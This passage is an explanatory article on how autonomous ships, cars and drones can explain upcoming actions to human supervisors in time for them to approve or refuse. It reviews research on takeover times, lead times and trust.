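# Ahead-of-Time Explanation: Telling a Human Supervisor Why an Autonomous System Will Act Before It Does

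## What is an ahead-of-time explanation?

An ahead-of-time explanation is a statement of what an autonomous system will do next and why, given to the system's human supervisor before it acts. Autonomous ships, cars, robots and software agents choose many of their own actions, but they often have a supervisor who can stop them. The explanation should help the supervisor decide whether to allow the action.

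Suppose a ferry is crossing a fjord and a cargo ship is approaching almost head-on. Software called a collision avoidance system tracks nearby vessels, predicts their paths and controls the ferry's course and speed to avoid them. In one minute, it will turn the ferry to starboard (right). An officer must either accept the turn or take over. A message on the officer's screen describes the coming turn and the reason for it: on its present course the ferry would pass 50 metres from the cargo ship, and after the turn the distance will be 400 metres.

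The distances in this example are imaginary, but the officer's job is realistic. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, a study from Norway, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) also have the human either approve the manoeuvre the software proposes or take control of the vessel. They expect ships to need this kind of supervision for the foreseeable future because traffic at sea and the rules for avoiding collisions are both complex.

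### One minute on the ferry

| Time | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The message about the turn appears | Ahead-of-time explanation |
| 0 to 60 seconds | The officer considers it and responds | Lead time |
| 60 seconds | The software orders the turn | Decision point |
| 5 minutes | The two ships pass each other, and the simulation ends | End of the prediction horizon |

The officer is the supervisor, the person who watches the system and can approve, refuse or take over. The ferry is the ownship, the vessel that the collision avoidance system controls. The decision point is when the system commits to a new action, and the lead time is the interval between the explanation and that moment. The officer has those sixty seconds to read the message, check it against the view from the window and, if they refuse the action, take the controls.

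The prediction horizon is how far into the future a simulation or planner predicts. On the ferry, it must be much longer than the lead time. Software that predicts only sixty seconds ahead can at best determine that a turn is coming. To give the 400 metres as a reason, the software must also predict the paths of both ships up to the point where they pass, five minutes away.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) uses $t_E$ for the time of an explanation and $t_X$ for the time of the event it explains. The explanation comes before the event if $t_E < t_X$, during it if $t_E = t_X$, and after it if $t_E > t_X$. The lead time is $t_X - t_E$. For a supervisor, requiring only that $t_E < t_X$ is too weak, because a message half a second before the event would meet that condition and still be useless.

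The common label "post hoc" can mislead for ahead-of-time explanations. Jose and colleagues apply it to their own method because the method starts only once the planning software has found a manoeuvre. But the software finds that manoeuvre in a simulation of the near future, so the explanation follows the simulated decision and precedes the real one. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on military teams of people and AI systems, notes in a footnote that a person who anticipates a question may also explain a decision after making it but before announcing it.

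### What the idea leaves out

If the same message had appeared while the ferry was already turning, it would have explained the current action. The officer could still take over, but the ferry would be in mid-turn and the cargo ship's crew might have begun to respond. Jose and colleagues deliberately explain predicted events instead of the action in progress.

An explanation can also come long after the event. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "explainable agency" for the ability of autonomous systems to explain their decisions and the reasoning behind them. The paper concentrates on systems that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no human contact, and explain their actions afterwards. Its example is a military robot that plans and executes a mission, then debriefs a human supervisor by giving a summary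 and answering questions. To do this, the robot must store the options it considered, the reasons for its choices, what it did and where events departed from the plan.

Some of that content would be equally useful to the ferry's officer, especially the alternatives the system rejected and what it expected from each. But a debriefing draws on a record, which doesn't exist before the turn happens. A debriefing also comes too late to change the turn, though it may help the officer judge the next one.

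A predicted path on a chart tells the supervisor what the system will do before it acts, but not why. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested such a display with seven final-year deck officer students in a bridge simulator. The students played operators in charge of eight ships. When a ship's system alerted a student, the electronic chart showed a proposed route, and the student had at least sixty seconds before a manoeuvre became necessary. Each student worked through eight situations, and in four of them the proposed route avoided a collision but was not the best available.

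One of these poorer proposals involved two ships approaching from starboard. The route passed behind the first ship and only then turned to port, to keep more distance from the second, but to the students it looked like a turn to port that would take their own ship ahead of both. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 on average, and the ease of understanding how it had reached its suggestions at 59.

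The case of the two ships only partly supports the idea that supervisors need reasons. The students had misread what the ship would do, and a clearer picture of the route might have corrected them without any reasons. All seven asked for a function that would simulate the situation and show the outcome. Four wanted to know which of the collision regulations the system was using.

A bare request to take over does not even include the path. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes two roles for people who supervise ships remotely. A backup operator evaluates the incoming information and decides whether to take control, while a passive-control operator stands by until the system requests help. That request may tell the operator only that the automation needs a human. The ferry's officer,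 by contrast, has to judge whether the manoeuvre the software has prepared is a good one.

### Three levels of awareness

To judge the manoeuvre, the officer needs to know what is going on, which human factors researchers call situation awareness. The usual definition, which the National Academies committee adopted, comes from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, and has three levels. At level 1, perception, the officer sees the cargo ship and notes its bearing and speed. At level 2, comprehension, the officer recognises that the two vessels are on a collision course. At level 3, projection, the officer anticipates where the ferry and the cargo ship will be in five minutes.

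The software is part of the situation too. Endsley's (2019) conference slides, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, list what people need to understand about an autonomous system, including what it will do in the near future and whether it can handle the coming conditions or the person has to intervene. An ahead-of-time explanation mainly supports this kind of projection, so it belongs at Level 3. The reason it gives belongs at Level 2, because it lets the officer see how the turn follows from the situation. An officer who sees that might predict the next turn unaided.

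In Endsley's account, however, people project what will happen from their own comprehension of the situation. An officer who reads a forecast off a screen relies on a projection they didn't make, including any error in it.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, adapts Endsley's levels into a scheme for what an autonomous agent should show its operator. The first level covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second adds its reasoning and the constraints it is working under, and the third adds the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. The message on the ferry includes something from each level but does not mention uncertainty.

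Chen and colleagues expected all three levels together to help operators decide whether to intervene. But they acknowledged that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short, which complicates the case for adding reasons. An officer with sixty seconds to spare might do just as well with "Turning to starboard, will pass at 400 metres" as with the full message.

Some evidence suggests that navigators like help with projection. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested several layers of display information in simulators with nautical students and licensed navigators, who preferred the layers that supported Level 3. But the layers did not improve awareness evenly across the levels, and the researchers observed a tendency toward passive decisions. A supervisor who likes a forecast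 may accept it without checking it, so this preference doesn't clearly show that forecasts improve supervision.

### Transparency and explanation

Jose and colleagues follow Endsley in separating transparency, which means showing what a system perceives and is doing, from explainability, which means giving the objectives and reasoning behind its actions. Marking the cargo ship in red and drawing the planned track on the ferry's screen is transparency, while the comparison of 50 metres with 400 is an explanation.

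Some researchers use "transparency" for both showing what a system will do and explaining why. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues use it to cover what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The simplest version of their sample display for a head-on encounter shows a coming 12-degree turn to starboard, the letters GW for "give way", and the planned track over three steps of six minutes each. A fuller version also marks the ships that the system treats as important and the directions in which its own ship has room to manoeuvre. These additions come close to giving a reason for the turn, so the difference between showing and explaining is one of degree.

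The distinction between transparency and explanation matters mainly because, according to Endsley, they differ in timing. Her 2019 slides describe explanations as often backward-looking and transparency as real-time. According to a summary of another of her talks in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, the best support for situation awareness is transparency that is "current and prospective", while explainable AI is "primarily retrospective" and helps people build mental models, their lasting picture of how a system works. The National Academies committee similarly thought that people who must decide quickly in a changing situation will rely on the live display, while explanations will mostly improve their understanding for later occasions.

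An ahead-of-time explanation therefore has the content of an explanation and the timing of a forecast, which this literature tends to treat separately. The committee did not rule out combining them. It objected to extensive explanations at moments of high workload, but that objection may not apply to a single sentence about two distances. It also accepted that people can use explanations before a decision when they have the capacity to take them in, and it listed as a research question whether people should get such information in advance, in real time or afterwards.

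### The three claims

Most of the ideas that Jose and colleagues combined in April 2026 are older. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) argued that agents should offer explanations unasked, to avoid surprising a teammate and damaging trust. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a version of this for robots that work from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. When such a robot adopts a plan, it marks any action that a person would not expect to follow the one before, and explains that action before carrying it out.

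A robot of this kind can read its next actions off its plan. The system that Jose and colleagues used cannot always do so, because it replans every five seconds and a turn one minute away may not yet be in any plan, so it has to find the turn by simulation. Running an agent's reasoning without acting on it also has precedents. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes how a nuclear inspector could ask a rover why it can't go to a certain place, and the rover's software would "dry-run" the instruction and explain why it fails. The paper also cites an earlier agent that replicated its own reasoning internally to assess the ethical consequences of its actions.

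The design of Jose and colleagues rests on three claims. They hold that explanations are more effective when they concern future events, since a supervisor needs time to process an explanation before responding. Their study did not test this, because its four experienced mariners saw every explanation ahead of the turn and there was no comparison condition. They also claim that forward simulation, running a model of the ship and its surroundings faster than real time, can produce such explanations. Their working program does this, although it ran in simulated traffic and was given the exact positions of the other vessels. Finally, they treat predicted states as less reliable the further ahead the simulation runs, so they stop it at a time limit, but they do not report how quickly the reliability falls. Explaining a turn earlier would give the ferry's officer more time to think, but the turn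 would be less certain to happen.

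## Why does a supervisor need the explanation before the decision?

The ferry's officer had sixty seconds between the message and the turn. In that time the officer has to notice the message, read it, judge whether the turn is sensible and, if it isn't, act on the controls. Then the ship has to obey. An explanation can help the officer intervene only if all of this fits into the lead time:

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{act}} + T_{\text{vehicle}} < t_X - t_E$$

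If the explanation comes during or after the action, the lead time is zero or negative, so even the quickest supervisor cannot stop the action from starting.

The numbers below are illustrative and only show how the sum works.

| Step | Car | Slow-turning ship |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 1 s | 5 s |
| Read or hear it | 3 s | 10 s |
| Judge the action | 2 s | 20 s |
| Act on the controls | 1 s | 5 s |
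| Vehicle responds | 1 s | 60 s |
| Total | 8 s | 100 s |

If this car explains a lane change ten seconds ahead, the driver has two seconds to spare, but an explanation five seconds ahead comes three seconds too late. On the ship, the human steps take forty seconds and the ship takes another sixty to respond, so the ferry's one-minute lead time would be forty seconds too short.

The vehicle's share of the time depends on what the supervisor wants to do. An officer who refuses the turn needs only forty seconds, because the ship takes almost no time to stay on its present course. An officer who wants a different manoeuvre under way by the decision point needs the full hundred. The decision point can be a stricter deadline than necessary, because a ship may still be able to change course safely after it. The supervisor's time budget, the time available before a response would come too late,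 is the time until whichever deadline applies minus the vehicle's response time.

Adding a reason to a bare alarm gives the supervisor something to read, which takes time, but it may reduce the time they spend judging. Whether the total time rises or falls depends on the message and the person, and only measurement can show which.

### Takeover times in cars

Most measurements of how quickly people respond come from automated driving. In a typical experiment the car drives itself while the driver reads, plays a game or watches a video. The car then gives a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control, and the researchers time the response.

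*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a small turn of the wheel or a press on the brake. One meta-analysis it cites covers 520 cases, with mean takeover times that range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. The average across 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers is 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not match those from real cars.

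Takeover times also have a long right tail. Some drivers need far longer than the mean, so a system that allows only for the average driver will give them too little time. Takeover time also varies with driving conditions. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

These times include little judgment, because the driver knows that control is coming back and has no proposal to assess. The ferry's officer must decide whether the software's turn is better than the alternatives, which should take longer, although an officer who is already watching the screen doesn't have to stop playing a game first.

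### Time to spare

A driver who has taken the wheel still has to steer round the obstacle. Driving researchers usually count the time budget up to the obstacle itself, and the review splits it in two:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

The studies in the review recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The buffer is the time left in the budget after the driver's first input. From the studies with usable figures, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time comes after the driver has responded.

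The same three researchers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint, studied the buffer in a simulator at Delft University of Technology (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 2025). 57 drivers travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway, and each went through nine takeovers, which combined three traffic densities with three versions of a memory task. The request always came seven seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. The driver had to change lanes to avoid it, and nobody crashed. Drivers who had five to six seconds left after resuming control were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked more gently than those with less time.

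This is weaker evidence for a five-to-six-second buffer than it sounds, because the researchers did not assign the buffers. Drivers had a fixed seven seconds, so they had five or six left only if they responded within one or two. Some of the smooth manoeuvres may therefore be due to quick drivers or easy situations. The experiment also could not test buffers longer than seven seconds, so the levelling-off the researchers report between five and six may only reflect where their data end.

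The drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. Their answers gave an estimated preferred time budget of 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, or about 8.7 seconds for a driver who needs three seconds to take over.

More time may not always be better. The review proposes that results improve as the time budget grows, peak, and then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. That curve is a sketch not fitted to data, and in one of the reviewed studies elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. How early a supervisor should get an explanation is a separate design question that depends on more than response times.

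### What people do with extra time

People who have very little time to take over respond quickly but control the car less well. In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 37 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The drivers supervised a car that needed no hands on the wheel until the vehicle in front braked, leaving them three or five seconds before a collision. They drove once while only watching the road and once while also doing a "2-back" task, which involves comparing each item in a series with the one two places earlier. Drivers with three seconds responded faster than those with five, but steered more erratically afterwards. The memory task had no consistent effect on the speed or quality of their response.

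A busy supervisor may not cope as well as an idle one. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that braking for the car in front is so well practised that it needs little conscious thought, and that mental load may impair lane changes or hazard spotting more. The ferry's officer has to think consciously about a proposed manoeuvre and the reason for it, so the braking result may not apply to that task.

People may also use up some of any extra time by responding more slowly. Goodridge and colleagues cite two earlier analyses in which response times grew by 0.27 and 0.33 seconds for each extra second available. At those rates, a supervisor who gets ten more seconds keeps about seven of them.

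A test-track experiment suggests that the loss can be much smaller. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) studied 48 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Seventeen got a takeover request 9 seconds before their car would reach an obstacle, and sixteen got theirs 18 seconds before. The other fifteen steered for themselves while adaptive cruise control managed their speed. A person in the back seat drove the "automated" cars, using a steering wheel and pedals that the participant could not see. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead.

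The researchers chose nine seconds by adding two times, much as in the inequality above. Drivers in an earlier study had needed up to six seconds to switch off the automation, and the obstacle would come into view three seconds before impact.

| Average time after the request | 9 s budget | 18 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
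| First look at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road until the obstacle | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

Doubling the budget delayed the switch-off by 0.58 seconds, whereas one of the earlier analyses would have predicted 2.43 seconds. The data are also compatible with no delay. The drivers could spend most of the extra time looking around. The obstacle was briefly visible from the top of a hill, and 12 of the 16 drivers with the early request said they had noticed it before the car in front moved aside, compared with 6 of the 17 with the late one. The early group also began to steer sooner, 3.2 seconds before reaching the obstacle instead of 2.5. Every driver in the experiment avoided it.

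Three drivers who got the early request took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two failed on their first attempt with the buttons. The third had both feet on the seat and was busy with a phone and a notebook. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late or even crashed with the late request. The average driver, who took 4.4 or 5.0 seconds, would have had enough time with either request.

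The message in this experiment read "Autopilot ending" and gave no reason. The benefit came from lead time alone.

An earlier study with the same obstacle more closely resembles supervision. Drivers monitored a nearly perfect assistance system that gave them no warning, and about a third crashed. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. A message that the car would continue straight might have corrected that expectation, but the study did not include one.

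### Minutes instead of seconds at sea

The officer in the table was on the bridge and needed forty seconds. If the supervisor is elsewhere on board, the human steps can take minutes. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to captain a ship, about times a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The researchers treated the ship as autonomous from the captain's point of view because it had been running without the captain until the call.

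The captains said that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, though a few needed as much as ten. For their most stressful call, they recalled having 8.1 minutes on average and using 3.1. Most therefore had time to spare, but 8.1 minutes would be too short for a captain who needs ten.

These figures come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console ashore would not have to make. They fit a ship whose small crew may rest until the system calls them. At 18 knots, the ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. An explanation that appears sixty seconds before a turn would come too late for a captain in bed, however clear it was.

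Future officers may need even longer to respond. Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond* that automation may leave newer seafarers with less skill and experience. In the survey, however, the captains' experience had almost no correlation with the time they said they needed.

The survey also weakly suggests that content matters. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains rated the junior officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge equipment's messages and alarms as effective. A junior officer can explain what has happened and why it is a problem, but can also answer questions, so these ratings do not show that an explanation on a screen would be as effective.

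### Adding a reason to the warning

A simulator study at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) separated the effect of an early warning from that of a reason. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) had 23 people aged 21 to 29 play a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone. Another vehicle nearby was behaving dangerously. A beep fifteen seconds before the critical situation always meant that the driver had to take over. Each participant experienced four versions:

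| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Nothing | Beep | 6.57 |
| Reason only | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 5.53 |
| Advance notice only | Notice of the coming request | Beep | 2.48 |
| Advance notice and reason | Notice with the reason | Beep | 5.35 |

Participants rated time pressure on a 20-point scale, and their ratings differed significantly between the versions. No other questionnaire measure, including trust, showed a significant difference.

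Advance notice with a reason was the most popular option, with 13 people ranking it first. Nobody ranked the ordinary request, a plain beep, first, and 16 people ranked it last. People's preference was mostly for the advance notice rather than the reason. Notice without a reason came a close second, and the difference between the two rankings was not significant. A reason without advance notice was not significantly more popular than the beep.

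The time-pressure ratings show the same pattern. They averaged 2.48 with advance notice alone and 5.35 with both notice and a reason, nearly as high as with a reason but no notice. In the interviews, eight people complained that the combined version took too long or gave too much information. One preferred the plain notice because it let them form their own idea of the situation.

The length of the message probably explains much of this. The example in the paper describes the erratic car, says its driver may be ill or drunk, and then tells the participant to take over before the construction zone. In English it is 35 words long, or about fourteen seconds of speech at an ordinary pace. When the message began after the beep, $T_{\text{read}}$ in the inequality took up nearly the whole time budget for taking over. One participant understood the beep but then forgot to take over because the explanation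 was distracting.

Wiehr and colleagues report rankings, questionnaires and interviews, but not how quickly or safely people took over. Because of the pandemic, they had fewer participants than the 48 they planned. They also scripted the warnings, so the simulated system made no predictions, and they admit that no car could predict that somebody nearby would run a red light thirty seconds later.

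The participants had to take over regardless of what the explanation said, so a reason could not change their decision. A reason is more useful to a supervisor who can approve or refuse the action, because it can inform that choice. The study did not test this.

### Displaced transparency

The participant who forgot to take over is an example of a more general problem. People hand work to automation because they are short of time or attention, and they are often busiest when the system acts. They then have to divide their attention between their other tasks and information about what the system is doing and why. Sometimes that information cannot reach them at all, for example when an enemy jams a drone's radio link. One proposed solution, "displaced transparency", is to provide the information at a quieter time, either before or after the action.

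Suppose a drone and its supervisor agree on a plan before a reconnaissance mission. The drone will spend an hour flying to an area and another hour searching it for a target. If it has found one by then, it will stay and watch it. Otherwise it will leave. Forty-five minutes into the flight, the supervisor knows without receiving a message roughly where the drone is, why it is going there and that it will start searching in 15 minutes. If the drone later reports only that it is watching something, the supervisor can work out from the plan that it found a target.

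The reasoning is that people need explanations mainly where their picture of a situation differs from the system's. Planning and training bring the two pictures closer together in advance, and debriefings do so for the next occasion. During the action, the system can then explain only what is unexpected. Preparation shortens the time for reading and judging in the inequality. An officer who already knows which collision rules the software follows and how much distance it tries to keep could understand "giving way to the cargo ship" at a glance.

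The case for displaced transparency rests largely on reasoning and on experience with human teams, and it only partly supports sending a message sixty seconds before a turn. In a crowded strait, the officer may be just as busy a minute before the turn as during it, so explaining it a minute earlier might not help. A briefing in harbour can cover general policies, but not this particular cargo ship. The explanation for a specific turn has to wait until the software can predict that turn, and should then be short.

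### Explanations during and after the action

The inequality applies to stopping an action before it begins. An explanation that arrives mid-turn may still help the officer correct the turn, or keep them from undoing a sensible manoeuvre halfway through.

Explanations after the action have uses that do not depend on the time budget. Debriefing, a form of displaced transparency, prepares the officer for the next turn. It can also show the company that the system acted for a bad reason, so that the company can change the software. After an accident, investigators need to know what the system did and what the supervisor could have done about it. In their review, Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes over takeovers to rely heavily on the vehicle's data recorder, because a crash may be the fault of a system that gave the driver too little time. A record of when each explanation appeared and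 when the decision followed would show whether the supervisor had a real chance to refuse.

Supervision can fail even when the inequality holds, because an officer with two minutes to spare can still approve a bad turn without reading the reason. Researchers also cannot tell from response times whether people trust a system more when it explains itself beforehand. That requires experiments that vary the timing of the explanation.

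## Does explaining before the action work better than explaining during or after it?

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) directly compared explanations given before and after an action, and found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it explained its actions beforehand. But the study measured people's opinions of the car, not how well they supervised it, and the drives it compared differed in more than the timing of the explanation.

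The experiment took place in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan. The simulated car did all the driving and never asked the 32 participants to take over. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. The car responded to every event, and a voice explained the response at a different time in each drive:

| Drive | When the explanation came | Example |
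|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Never | None |
| Before | 7 seconds before the action | "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." |
| After | Within 1 second after the action | "Emergency vehicle on shoulder, changed lanes." |
| Permission | 7 seconds before the car asked for approval | "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" |

After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car on seven-point scales covering qualities such as competence and predictability. Trust was highest when the explanation came before the action, and significantly higher than with no explanation (p = .013), an explanation afterwards (p = .018) or a request for permission (p = .04). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two drives had the same effect on trust.

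Explaining by itself made no significant difference to the ratings when the researchers compared the average of the "before" and "after" drives with the drive that had no explanation (p = .482). Mental workload (p = .09) and anxiety (p = .666) also did not differ significantly between the four drives.

Du and colleagues interpret the trust result through uncertainty reduction theory, which began as an account of how strangers get to know each other. People want to know what others are about to do, and an advance explanation gives them time to prepare. It should also keep the car's action from startling them. If so, advance explanations should have reduced anxiety, but they didn't. The researchers suggest that people with no driving to do may have had little anxiety to begin with.

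They also conclude that people preferred the car that explained itself beforehand to the one that explained itself afterwards, but their reported comparisons do not show this. Preference was significantly higher in the "before" drive than in the "no explanation" and "permission" drives, but they report no significant difference between "before" and "after".

### Different events in each drive

The appendix reveals a more serious problem. Each drive had its own set of events:

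| Drive | Other vehicles | Police | Change of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Swerving vehicle ahead | Police car stopped on the shoulder | Roadworks ahead |
| Before | Oversized vehicle blocking the road | Police car approaching from behind | Heavy traffic ahead |
| After | Truck that stopped abruptly | Police car stopped on the shoulder | Hazard on the road |
| Permission | Vehicle with its hazard lights flashing | Police car approaching from behind | Unclear lane markings |

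The "before" and "after" drives had no events in common. A truck that stops abruptly might lower people's trust in the car regardless of when the explanation comes, while a slow, oversized vehicle might not. The car also acted differently in the two drives. It changed lanes twice in the "after" drive, but in the "before" drive it slowed down for one event and stopped for another.

The researchers included one event of each type in every drive, and they varied the order of the drives and of the event types. But they did not separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the events, because each timing always came with its own three events. They could have done so by rotating the events between the drives, so that some people heard about the truck beforehand and others afterwards.

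In the DFKI study of takeover warnings, Wiehr and colleagues randomly paired the versions of the warning with four traffic scenarios. Drivers clearly preferred hearing the reason thirty seconds ahead to hearing it fifteen seconds ahead. The average ranks were 1.70 and 2.83 out of 4, where 1 is best.

The experiment with the better design found a preference for early explanations but no effect on trust. It was small, and each driver experienced every version only once, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Both explanations came before the driver had to be in control, so the experiment did not test an explanation after the event.

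### Trust and supervision

Even without the problem of the events, the Michigan result would not show that advance explanations improve supervision. Participants could not take the wheel while the car was driving itself. The researchers told them this, and also that the car could drive safely entirely on its own. In the "permission" drive, people could refuse an action by voice, but Du and colleagues report only participants' attitudes, not their refusals or approvals.

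The car also made no mistakes for the participants to catch. The researchers designed every action to be unexpected but reasonable, so the right response was always to let the car continue. An explanation that persuaded people to approve anything would therefore have done very well in this experiment.

A supervisor has to approve good actions and refuse bad ones, and more trust may help with the first task while harming the second. Suppose a supervisor judges 100 proposed actions, of which ten are dangerous. The table compares two imaginary styles of explanation:

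| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Safe actions refused, out of 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 89 | 93 |

With style B, supervisors make more correct decisions and would probably report more trust in the system. But they also let six dangerous actions through, compared with two under style A. Neither a trust rating nor a count of correct decisions would show this difference.

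Of the four drives, "permission" is most like the situation of the ferry's officer, who can accept or refuse a turn. People gave the car lower trust ratings in that drive than when it only announced what it would do. They also rated it as less intelligent (p = .041), perhaps because a car that asks seems unable to decide for itself. But when they ranked all four drives by trust at the end, "before" and "permission" did not differ significantly (p = .308), and both ranked above the other two.

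A supervisor's lower opinion of the system may not be a bad thing. Someone who suspects that the car's decision is uncertain might look at the road more carefully before agreeing, though the experiment can't show whether anyone did.

Other research confirms that people can feel informed without being informed. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, compared eight ways of presenting information with a takeover request, plus a baseline with none, in an online study of 225 people. The information improved people's subjective ratings, but abstract information did not improve their objective situation awareness.

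*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends evaluating a warning over the whole transfer of control, until the driver has carried out the manoeuvre, rather than relying only on a questionnaire about the message.

### The action and the reason

Several years before the Michigan experiment, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, distinguished "feedback", which explains a past event, from "feedforward", which alerts the driver to a coming one. They argued that drivers need feedforward to respond well and to trust that the car has a good reason for acting. Their experiment varied the content of the messages but gave them all about one second before the car acted, so it did not compare feedforward with feedback.

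In their study, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford University. They steered and controlled the speed, but the car braked automatically when something such as a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard no message. A second heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message although it describes what the car is doing. A third heard the reason, "Obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

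Students who heard only the action drove worst. They ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. For students who did not hear the action, hearing the reason made no difference to their driving.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave responsibility to the car. The car was responsible only for braking, but drivers who took a passive role may also have paid less attention to their steering. The researchers also suggest that the message leaves drivers wondering why the car is braking.

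The combined message seemed to help the students drive most safely, but they felt worst about it. The researchers think it gave the students too much to process at once. The students felt best about hearing the reason alone, so choosing a message by questionnaire would have meant choosing one that seemed to help less.

The driving result is fairly weak, however. The researchers looked at six measures, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only trips over the road's edge differed significantly. The reported test statistic, F(1, 60) = 6.92, corresponds to a p-value of about .011, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing six measures. The paper's averages for people's feelings run in the opposite direction to the scale it describes, so readers must rely on the researchers' wording to know which message people disliked.

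One second is also too short for a supervisor to refuse the action, since drivers typically need two or three seconds to resume control. Any benefit of the messages must have come from preparing drivers for the braking or helping them afterwards. The experiment is better evidence that the content of a message matters than that a one-second warning lets people intervene.

### How the advice to explain first took hold

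Du and colleagues summarise several more experiments done by 2018. In a 2016 study by Koo and others, drivers who heard a reason before the car acted were less anxious and more alert, and felt more in control. In a 2017 study by Forster and others, people gave higher trust ratings to a car that announced and explained its actions in advance. But in a 2018 study by Körber and others, explaining takeover requests afterwards did not raise trust significantly, although people felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better.

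Koo's dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, also includes two experiments that used a real car on public roads and a visual display instead of a voice. Drivers again strongly preferred to be kept informed, and advance alerts reduced their anxiety and increased their trust.

Du and colleagues note that explanations raised trust in the studies that gave them beforehand but not in the one that gave them afterwards. However, the explanations also differed in content. Körber's drivers learned why the car had handed control back to them, while drivers in the other studies learned why the car was doing something itself. People may react differently to these two kinds of explanation, whatever the timing.

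A two-page 2018 paper by Haspiel and others compared the timings. According to *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), it found a pattern suggesting more trust when the explanation came before the action. The 2018 paper is not clearly independent evidence, because six of its seven authors also wrote the 2019 paper.

Later researchers have treated the matter as nearly settled in favor of explaining before the action, but their apparent agreement rests largely on the work of one group in Michigan and on how people felt about the car. *To Explain or Not to Explain* says existing studies agree that explanations are more meaningful before the action, though it adds that some situations need an explanation more than others. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) recommends explaining before the vehicle acts and cites the finding about trust.

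### Evidence from people's responses

There is also some evidence about behaviour, but it comes from separate experiments. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) review two of them in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*. In one, drivers took significantly longer to grab the steering wheel when an explanation accompanied the takeover request. In the other, an early explanation of an appropriate upcoming manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision.

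Together these results suggest that people do better when an explanation comes before the request than when the two come together. But the drivers who grabbed the wheel late did not need to understand the situation to respond, so the explanation could only hinder them. The early explanation also gave an early warning, and the warning alone might have produced the faster responses.

Gundappa and colleagues' own experiment used a more useful measure, whether people chose the right solution. Participants played operators helping a drone that had run into trouble. In one situation, strong winds at high altitude made the drone unstable while its camera showed a mountain. An operator who looked only at the picture might make the drone climb to avoid the mountain, when it needed to descend out of the wind.

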